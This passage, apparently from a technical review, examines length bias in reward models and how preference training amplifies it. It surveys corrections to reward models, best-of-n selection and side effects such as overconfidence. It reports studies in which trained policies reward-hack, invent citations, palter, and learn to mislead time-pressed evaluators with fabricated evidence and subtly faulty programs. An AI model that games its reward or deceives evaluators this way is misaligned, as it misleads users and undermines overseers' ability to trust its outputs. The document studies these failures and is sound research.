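Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the apparent benefit of preference training came from length. Training made the policies' answers longer on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (a token is a word or part of one). The team sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each group. The improvement within groups accounted for only 2 percent of the total rise in score on WebGPT, 27 percent for the conversations and 53 percent for Stack Exchange, where the answers had been close to the maximum length from the start.

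The team then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 - |length/target - 1|

With the 156-token target used for WebGPT, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, whatever they contain. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

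| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length formula, no penalty for drifting from the starting model | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula reproduced three quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. The simulated annotators may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the gain. On WebGPT and the conversations, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers the formula produced, yet it won at most about half of its comparisons.

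Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting made the difference. It discourages repetition and other easy ways to fill space, so the policy has to reach the target by being more descriptive. If they are right, rewarding length produced some real content. The result still reflects poorly on the reward models, which were barely more useful than a word count despite having learned from thousands of comparisons. The experiments used small models from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

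Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to keep a reward model from relying on length. They trained two models together, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 560 million, and combined their outputs to predict which answer people preferred. The small model had a higher learning rate, and its text input was blurred with random noise, so that it would pick up only simple patterns such as length. Once the small model accounts for what length predicts, training pushes the large one less toward learning it. After training, the team discarded the small model and used the large one.

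The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with one starting model, BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with another, LLaMA. The small model, which was meant to learn shortcuts, could also have learned patterns other than length, including some that reflect quality. At the largest size Shen and colleagues tested, it matched 66.7 percent of votes, compared with 67.5 percent for the main model. A rule that always picks the longer answer rarely does that well, so discarding the small model probably also discarded useful information.

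### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They treat the quality of an answer as the sum of two parts:

quality = desirability + information mass

Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question, measured by the answer's conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the text the question leaves unpredictable). It tends to grow with length.

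Their experiments try to change one part at a time, with GPT-4 both writing and judging the answers. To vary desirability, the team asked for biased, illogical or contradictory answers with about the same information mass as ordinary ones, and these lost most comparisons. An ordinary answer pasted three times, which adds length but no information, also lost most comparisons, as did a long answer full of loosely related detail. GPT-4 therefore didn't reward length alone, at least when the padding was this obvious. To vary information mass, the team asked for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and the detailed ones won most often.

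People judged some of the same comparisons. Hu and colleagues also repeated them with opposing answers from the same 200-word range of lengths.

| Answers | Share of human votes against ordinary GPT-4 answers | Share against GPT-4 answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, the concise answers score 2.11 below ordinary ones and 0.87 below length-matched ones. The difference of 1.24 can't be attributed to length alone, because GPT-4 leaves things out when it writes a shorter answer, so matching the length also removes part of the difference in content. The length ranges are also so wide that "No." and a 150-word explanation would count as similar in length.

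The two parts are also less separate than the formula suggests. Correctness is part of desirability, but extra claims add chances of error along with information mass. Information mass rises with false or irrelevant claims as well as useful ones, as does the measure of unique content that Hou and colleagues used.

Hu and colleagues report that ten commonly used reward models gave detailed answers higher scores than concise ones, which they call length bias. But the detailed answers also contained more information, so the higher scores could equally be proper credit for completeness.

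### When length deserves some credit

Methods for removing length bias often treat every question alike. One balances the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. Another, called ODIN, trains one score that follows length and another that doesn't, then discards the first.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that such uniform corrections go too far because the value of length depends on the question. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" usually wants a longer answer than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. Their own reward model has a quality score, a length score and a weight that it predicts from the question:

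score = quality + weight × length score

One comparison of the methods used WebGPT votes and separated the pairs that the longer answer won from those that the shorter answer won.

| Reward model | Votes matched | Errors when the longer answer had won | Errors when the shorter answer had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
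| Weight set by the question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uniform corrections lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The error rates imply that the longer answer had won about 59 percent of the pairs, so neither corrected model did better than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that balancing lowered accuracy more, from 61.5 to 52.6 percent on WebGPT and from 70 to 61.9 percent on Stack Exchange. On the conversations, balancing lowered accuracy by 7 points and hardly reduced the correlation with length.

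These losses are weaker evidence for Bu and colleagues than they appear. Accuracy here means agreement with annotators, so a reward model that stopped imitating careless votes for the longer answer would improve but lose accuracy. Bu and colleagues also call the pairs won by longer answers "length-sensitive", which implies that the questions needed long answers, but they sorted the pairs only by which answer won. Any correction that makes a model favour length less will tend to raise its errors on those pairs and lower them on pairs won by shorter answers.

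The adaptive method beat the ordinary reward model in only two of five tests. It gained one point on WebGPT and almost two on a set of general conversations, but lost 0.3 to 1.7 points on Stack Exchange and with two other starting models. It beat both uniform corrections every time. In a separate test on Reddit questions from categories including legal advice and baking, its dependence on length followed human raters' preferences in each category more closely than ODIN's did.

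Their main point still seems right, since a question about whether to settle a lawsuit needs a longer answer than one about a filing deadline. But the weight applies to all length, including padding. If the model learns that legal questions deserve long answers, it will give the answer that only repeats "No." about the same credit for length as the answer that names the remedy.

### Verbose and hedged answers to mathematics questions

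Newer reward models can have the opposite fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without its conclusion changing. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

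| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Malik and colleagues' model, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
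| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it chose the correct one 84 percent of the time when that one was much longer, evidently because it was picking the longer text. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to keep length bias out of the training data, were 7.5 to 25 percentage points less accurate when the correct solution was much longer. They chose the concise wrong solution in 29 to 44 percent of those pairs, compared with an error rate of 15 to 25 percent when the lengths were similar.

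The correction changes the reward model's internal state at the end of an answer and requires no retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged that state over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. They then removed the state's component along that direction before the last layer turned the state into a score. With the correction, the oldest model's apparent skill disappeared, and three of the four newer models recovered most of what they had lost. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

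The newer models may not have penalised length itself. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and context, so the verbose solutions contained more than padding, and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. When the same reward models scored 64 ordinary solutions to each problem, the four newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between -0.02 and 0.03). These models may have been responding to the laboured style of the rewritten solutions.

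Fein and colleagues also tested hedging. On four sets of questions, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and compared it with a plainly stated wrong one. The hedge reduced how often the reward models chose the correct answer by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by between 9 and 31 points for individual models. On MMLU, a set covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine, the models scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 31 to 57 percent of the time. Crowdworkers similarly found the fewest errors in the most assertive answers, although the hedging experiment doesn't show that the models learned this from annotators.

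### From school mathematics to medicine and law

School mathematics suits this test because once a solution has reached the right number by valid steps, further explanation may help a pupil but can't change the answer. In medicine, an extra sentence may contain a necessary warning, such as that pregnant women should not take the drug. A reward model might be right to score a 477-word solution to a sum below a shorter one when both are correct, but marking down a medical answer for including such a warning would be dangerous.

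The hedge in the experiment, "I'm not entirely sure", also differs from most qualifications in legal or medical answers because it describes the speaker's confidence. The word "usually" in the fuller juror answer describes the law, and removing it would make the answer less accurate. Fein and colleagues didn't test whether reward models penalise both kinds of wording.

Even the concise solutions averaged 171 words and showed their working, so none resembled a bare "No." The experiment compared long correct solutions with shorter wrong ones, but the concern in specialist fields is that a reward model will score a long wrong answer above a short correct one. The oldest model would presumably do badly there, because its scores tracked length when it couldn't distinguish correct mathematics from incorrect. A newer model might do the same in a field where it lacks the knowledge to identify correct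 answers, but these results don't show whether it would. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended answers.

Developers have to measure the direction of the verbosity bias for each reward model. Of five models, one favoured verbose answers and four penalised them. A developer who assumed that every reward model favours long answers, and subtracted a fixed amount per word, would have made those four worse.

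### Subtracting a length curve

A developer can subtract more carefully by first estimating how much length affects the particular reward model's scores. The developer collects the scores of many answers, fits a curve for the average score at each length, and subtracts the curve's value at a new answer's length from that answer's score.

Suppose the curve puts an 11-word answer 1.00 above a one-word answer. The strongly biased reward model from the juror example scores "No.", the restated "No." and the fuller correct answer at 0, 1.20 and 1.39. Subtracting the curve's values changes these scores to 0, 0.20 and 0.39. This removes most of the credit for padding, but also most of the credit for the remedy, and the predicted vote for the fuller answer over "No." falls from 80 to 60 in 100. The same subtraction changes the less biased model's scores from 0, 0.20 and 1.39 to 0, -0.80 and 0.39,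 so that model now heavily penalises the restated answer, which it had barely favoured before.

This correction removes the credit for useful context along with the bias. If longer answers score higher partly because they contain more useful context, the curve being subtracted includes the value of that context.

The curve can also misestimate the effect of length. Fein and colleagues tested a 2025 calibration method of this kind by Huang et al. (a different team from the one behind the Chinese legal benchmark). Across all answers to a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same instruction, however, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics it rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and the reward models became slightly worse at picking a correct solution out of 64.

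One possible explanation is that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so a reward model can happen to give higher scores overall to questions that call for long answers. The pooled curve then rises with length even if length makes no difference within any question, and subtracting it introduces a penalty on longer answers. On the general instructions, three of the four newer reward models did go from scoring longer answers slightly higher to scoring them lower after the subtraction.

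### One answer under two questions

Cai and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the question. This response-conditioned comparison has four steps:

1. Take a pair of answers from the ordinary votes, one chosen and one rejected.
2. Write a version of the question with a length limit that the chosen answer breaks. Train the reward model to score the chosen answer higher under the original question than under the limited one.
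3. Write another version with a limit that the rejected answer meets. Train the model to score the rejected answer higher under this version than under the original.
4. Use the usual Bradley–Terry loss for both comparisons.

For the juror pair, step 2 could add "Answer in five words or fewer." The fuller correct answer should then score lower than it does under the plain question. In step 3, "No." should score higher with the limit than without it. Each comparison uses the same answer text, so length alone can't explain the result, and the model has to take the question into account. The original votes still influence the scores, because training under the plain question raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's.

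This method takes better account of context than a length curve, since it doesn't penalize a long answer when the asker has set no limit. It would also help the clerk who asks for one word. But few people who ask about jurors or ibuprofen state a length, and the added limits don't directly teach the model whether an extra sentence fills a gap or repeats what was already said. Cai and colleagues report improvements both in judging quality and in following length limits. When they instead simply added limits to ordinary pairs, the models quickly learned to obey the limits, but their accuracy on quality rose at first and then fell.

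Singhal and colleagues used a cruder method to make the reward depend on the question. They added training pairs that rank a rejected answer to the right question above a chosen answer to a different question. The off-topic answer may well be the longer one, so length is a poor guide to which answer ranks higher. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose by a point. Of their three changes to the reward model's training, only this one reduced the correlation without losing accuracy. The added pairs teach relevance, though, so they don't train the model to penalize padding in an on-topic answer.

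### Rewriting the training pairs

The most direct correction is to train the reward model on examples that vary length and content separately. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. They used GPT-4o-mini to write variants that changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, by adding or removing filler and repetition. They also had it write variants of the same length with worse content, for instance by removing details or substituting information.

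They then checked which preferences depended on length. When a reward model preferred one answer to another, they replaced one of the two with variants that had the same meaning but a different length, and counted how often the preference reversed. They labelled a pair length-biased if more than half of these comparisons reversed, which happened in 47 percent of pairs. This figure comes from one reward model and from pairs selected because the longer answer had won, so it is not an estimate of how often length sways people.

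Each length-biased pair, with a longer answer A and a shorter answer B, received two kinds of new training comparisons. In one, B beats a version of A cut to B's length. In the other, an original answer beats a variant of itself that has the same length but worse content.

In principle, this method spares useful context better than a length curve or response-conditioned comparison. The restated "No." would get no credit for its ten extra words, while the answer that names the remedy would beat an answer of equal length that doesn't. This works only if the rewriting keeps the meaning. Nobody can cut the fuller correct answer to one word without losing the remedy, and if such a cut were labelled "same meaning" in the data, the model would learn to give the remedy no credit. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to catch these failures, but it rejected fewer than 1 percent of the variants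 that were supposed to keep their meaning, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the classifier was lenient. The new label in favour of B also came from reversing a model's preference, and no person confirmed that B was the better answer.

The model's accuracy rose from 25 to 49 percent on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, but fell from 72 to 49 percent on ordinary chat questions. In the other three categories of the same benchmark, it ended between 49 and 53 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent on all of these tests, though Kim and colleagues describe the results as more balanced performance. The model had stopped relying on length but had learned little else to judge answers by.

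On factual questions with four answer choices, however, accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent, where guessing would give 25. A policy trained with the corrected reward model also won about twice as many length-adjusted comparisons as one trained with the original, and its answers were roughly half as long. The reward model had only 3 billion parameters and had low accuracy to begin with, so a stronger one might keep more of its accuracy.

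## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Developers train the policy, the model that writes the answers people read, to raise its score from the reward model. As a result, even if annotators only modestly prefer fuller answers, the policy can end up writing them almost every time.

### From a vote share to a habit

The usual training objective is a high average score, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that does best on this objective:

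new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all the scores for one question, so it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point. The size of the gaps between scores does matter, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

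Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write "No." and the fuller correct answer about jurors, which scores 1.39 higher.

| β | Odds of the fuller answer | How often the policy writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | About a million to 1 | Almost always |

At β = 1, the policy gives each answer as often as annotators chose it, so the 20 in 100 who preferred "No." would get it a fifth of the time. At β = 0.1, the policy would almost never answer "No.", even to the clerk filling in a yes-or-no box.

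*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same result from vote shares. With two answers, training multiplies each answer's old probability by its vote share raised to the power 1/β, which greatly over-represents the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers the extreme case of no penalty, where the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51 percent. With a penalty, and answers that start equally likely, the model would give the answer preferred by 51 percent 60 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98 percent of the time at β = 0.01.

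A starting model that usually writes the terse answer weakens this effect but doesn't prevent it. If the starting model writes the fuller answer only 20 percent of the time, the trained policy writes it 50 percent of the time at β = 1, 80 percent at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1.

Training can make the fuller wrong answer, which scored 0.41 above "No.", more or less common, depending on what else the policy can write. If all three juror answers start equally likely, the wrong one falls from 33 percent to 23 percent at β = 1 and 12 percent at β = 0.5, because the fuller correct answer scores higher still. But if the policy has never learned about directions to the jury and can write only "No." or the wrong answer, it gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time at β = 1, which matches the share of annotators who mistakenly preferred it. That rises to 69 percent at β = 0.5 and 98 percent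 at β = 0.1.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also raise the score without changing the policy. They sample n answers to a question, score them all and return the one with the highest score. If each sample has a 20 percent chance of being a fuller answer, the chance that at least one of the n is fuller is 1 - 0.8^n.

| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one is fuller |
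|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

If every fuller answer outscores every terse one, these are also the chances that the user gets a fuller answer. The size of the gap doesn't matter, because the method uses only the order of the scores. A reward model trained on a 51 percent majority would select fuller answers as often as one trained on an 80 percent majority.

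In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove general versions of both results. Best-of-n selection makes a trait more common if it is over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers, and penalised training does the same if the trait is positively correlated with exp(score/β). They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but the theorems apply to any trait, including fullness and the mere appearance of fullness.

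### Answers that look complete

A policy produces varied answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It can learn to write a false citation this way without detecting that the citation is false. If a reward model detects the signs of a complete answer better than it detects completeness, the easiest way to score well is to produce those signs. Singhal and colleagues got much of the benefit of preference training by rewarding length alone, and citations or confident reasons could raise the score just as well.

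Rare answers can matter a lot. Suppose half of a starting model's answers to a legal question are sound, and the reward model gives them a score of 1. Another 49 percent are flawed and score 0. The last 1 percent are also flawed, but they cite an invented case and score 3.

| Training | Share of answers that are flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| β = 1 | 34% |
| β = 0.5 | 55% |
| β = 0.25 | 98% |

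Mild training improves the policy, but stronger training with the same reward model ruins it. Best-of-n behaves similarly, returning flawed answers 8 percent of the time at n = 8 and 92 percent at n = 256. Shapira and colleagues warn of this reversal. Weak training makes a trait more common if answers with it score higher on average, but as training gets stronger, a few extreme scores can outweigh the average.

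An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. If the test pairs a sound answer from the starting model with a flawed one, this reward model scores the sound one higher 98 percent of the time.

Real training might stop before it reaches such rare answers. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that wrongly scored answers have little effect if the policy is very unlikely to write them. Their proof requires this probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof covers a simplified policy that answers one question, so it doesn't establish whether 1 percent is rare enough for a real model.

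Shang and colleagues also prove that some wrong scores help training. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it already writes often and fail to learn a better one that it writes rarely. A reward model that scored the mediocre answer too low would get the policy unstuck sooner. "No." could be such an answer. Scoring it too low would help if the policy can sometimes write the fuller correct answer, but would do harm if its only fuller answers are false.

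*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after preference training, more than 80 percent of the model's answers received the evaluator's top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48 percent. On a set of marketplace questions, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became much more common. A paltering answer would pass a check of its individual facts, like the true "No." that leaves out the exception.

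### Why accuracy on held-out votes can miss this

A test on held-out human comparisons counts a rare, exploitable error the same as any other. A second limitation is that common benchmarks contain answers from other models, while training applies the reward model only to what the current policy writes (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025). As training changes the policy, its answers may look less and less like those in the test.

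Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score would leave a reward model's accuracy unchanged, but at β = 1 it would raise the policy's chance of writing the fuller correct answer about jurors from 80 to 94 percent. The test votes may also contain the same missed errors as the training votes.

The test still has some value. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier study of ten reward models trained with different amounts of noise in their labels. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. In another comparison they cite, the most accurate of four reward models produced the weakest policy, but the policies' average results were only 1.2 points apart and came from single runs. Shang and colleagues weighted each ranking error by the harm it was expected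 to do in training. The weighted measure usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but it sometimes still predicted it poorly.

### Convincing people who have little time

If annotators miss errors, training could also produce answers whose errors are harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

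In one task, the policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct results. For the stories, the team trained one policy with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots. Programs earned the reward if they passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

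The team then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the story answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

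| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False-positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained policies produced more convincing fabricated evidence, more consistent arguments for wrong answers and subtler reasoning errors. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

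On the stories, evaluators went from rejecting more than half of the wrong answers to rejecting 30 to 35 percent. If annotators comparing answers caught errors that rarely, their rate would be below the 37.5 percent threshold calculated earlier, and a fuller wrong answer would outscore a terse correct one. A new reward model trained on their votes could then be worse than the old one.

The experiment has serious flaws, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories. Neither the policy nor the reward model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could improve little except the argument. The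 code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model. They used a newer policy, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the story again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the new policy's wrong answers fooled people more often. Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges often have no time to read long sources.

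The flawed version is poor evidence about ordinary preference training, as critics say, because most developers would try to give the policy enough information to answer. But it does resemble one situation in specialist fields, in which the reward model can't check a legal claim and the policy doesn't know the law. Training then has no correct fuller answer to reinforce, just as when the policy can write only "No." or the fuller wrong answer.

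### A length penalty with a side effect

If training exploits length, a developer can subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested what the policy does next. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and trained it on prompts from UltraFeedback. The score came from Skywork-Reward-V2, in the version built on Llama 3.1 8B, minus a penalty:

reward = reward model's score - λ × tokens/100

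They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each version four times, with β = 0.02 and 600 steps per run. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers (here four) to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Afterwards they gave each policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which require a written answer. For each trivia question, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

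| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty had the intended effect on length. At λ = 8, the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty is responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes.

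Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The correction removes one way of scoring well, and the model learns another. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and that reward models already favour confident wording. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models are less likely to choose a correct answer when a hedge comes before it.

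The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Average confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from the policy being wrong more often. The team didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training, or count how often the policy declined to answer. The policy showed no clear change in a third possible side effect, giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

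The size of the fall is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29 to 52 percent, compared with 53 to 58 percent without the penalty. With 1,000 questions per run, most of the width of the λ = 8 interval must come from differences between the four runs. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence are too small to be sure of.

The experiment used one small policy, trained briefly with one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single language model graded all the trivia answers. With a larger policy, the length penalty might shorten answers without losing facts, or it might have a different side effect. Trivia is also a poor stand-in for legal advice, where a shorter answer can omit an exception and still be marked correct. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage, but gives little idea of how often it does.

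### A removed bias and a displaced one

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed set of test answers can reliably catch such side effects, however many features it measures, and even if it includes the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but different starting policies. After training, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, displaces the bias in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth, making the answers worse.

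A smaller example shows how the starting policy can make the difference. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a long answer and 1 point for assertive wording, and a correction removes the point for length. The first starting policy writes long and short answers, assertive and hedged, in every combination equally often. The second writes only long hedged answers and short assertive ones, half of each. The formula at β = 1 gives these results:

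| Starting policy | Long answers, trained without and with the correction | Assertive answers, trained without and with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 73%, then 50% | 73%, then 73% |
| Long hedged or short assertive | 50%, then 27% | 50%, then 73% |

With the first policy, the correction removes the preference for length and doesn't change assertiveness. With the second, the preference for length had been limiting assertiveness, so assertiveness increases after the correction. The reward model gives any fixed set of answers the same scores in both cases, because the set doesn't show which features occur together in the policy's own writing.

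The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. To tell the outcomes apart, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy with and without the correction, or at least comparing best-of-n selections, and measuring the resulting answers. The measurements should cover true quality and other features, such as confidence and sycophancy, for at least two different starting models. True quality is hard to measure in medicine and law because someone still has to judge whether the new answers are correct. Features that nobody measures can also change unnoticed.

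Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere.

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but too few other features were measured | 12 |
| The correction's effect on quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

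The five include the length balancing tested by Singhal and colleagues. The resulting policy won only 44 percent of comparisons with the ordinary one on the conversations, but 57 percent on Stack Exchange. The five also include the correction by Fein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey. When used to pick the best of 64 answers, this correction improved the results for four of five reward models and worsened them for the other. Bu and colleagues' work is also among the five because quality fell with the balanced data they used for comparison, although it rose with their own adaptive method. The corrections by Shen, Cai and Kim and their colleagues are among the twelve.

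Some of the twelve may well have removed the bias cleanly, despite the missing evidence. But none of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's own answers, so none could have detected the side effect that Lamparth and colleagues found.

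## Ways to teach correctness separately from completeness

Developers can have correctness and completeness judged separately, because an overall vote mixes the two and correcting a reward model for length doesn't separate them. They then need a rule for combining the judgements into one reward, and a bad rule can mix the two again.

### A strict order or a weighted sum

The simplest rule adds up points, for example 2 for a correct conclusion and 1 for each useful addition. On the juror question, the correct answer "No." scores 2, but a wrong answer scores 3 if it makes three useful additions, such as describing directions to the jury, explaining who decides and saying when to raise the matter.

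Comparing answers on correctness first, and on additions only if they tie, ensures that any correct answer beats any wrong one. If each useful addition earns one point, raising the points for a correct conclusion from 2 to 10 would have the same effect only while answers contain fewer than ten useful additions, and a policy in training can learn to write more.

The main objection to a strict order is that it ignores how serious an error or omission is. Suppose one answer about ibuprofen contains no errors but leaves out the warning about late pregnancy, and another includes the warning but gives the wrong year for the drug's approval. If every claim counts towards correctness, a strict order ranks the answer without the warning higher. Elhassan and colleagues' rule for swapping clinicians' votes has the same weakness. A weighted sum can give the warning 5 points and subtract half a point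 for the wrong year. A sensible compromise is to apply the strict order only to the conclusion and to dangerous errors, and a weighted sum to everything else, but someone with training in the field then has to decide which errors are dangerous.

A strict order can also make missed errors more harmful. In the earlier calculation, 20 percent of the annotators who missed the error in the fuller wrong answer still chose "No." because they liked short answers. Under a strict order, annotators who miss the error treat the answers as tied on correctness, so they all choose the fuller one for its completeness. The share of votes for "No." then equals the share of annotators who catch the error.

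| Annotators who notice the error | Votes for "No." in 100, one overall vote | Votes for "No." in 100, strict order |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44 | 30 |
| 40% | 52 | 40 |
| 70% | 76 | 70 |

The error detection rate below which the wrong answer scores higher rises from 37.5 to 50 percent. Asking annotators to check correctness first may help them notice more errors, but detection would have to rise from 30 to 44 percent just to make up for the votes the correct answer loses. A strict order therefore suits labels from people or programs that can reliably check the answers.

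### A legal dataset built on a strict order

Franzone and colleagues built their legal dataset from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a manual for judges. They paired each question with six sets of passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors, and three contained only distractors. Four language models answered every question from every set, producing 2,400 answers.

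Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers, and a fixed rule compared them in this order:

1. Whether the model answered or abstained. Answering wins if the supporting passage is there, and abstaining wins if it isn't.
2. Faithfulness, meaning whether the passages support the answer.
3. Correctness of the conclusion, judged against the reference answer.
4. Completeness, meaning whether the answer includes the essential rule, condition or exception.

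The first difference decides the pair. If the supporting passage is missing, only the first criterion applies. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner.

| Deciding criterion | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answering or abstaining | 957 | 78% |
| Faithfulness | 169 | 14% |
| Correctness | 56 | 5% |
| Completeness | 38 | 3% |

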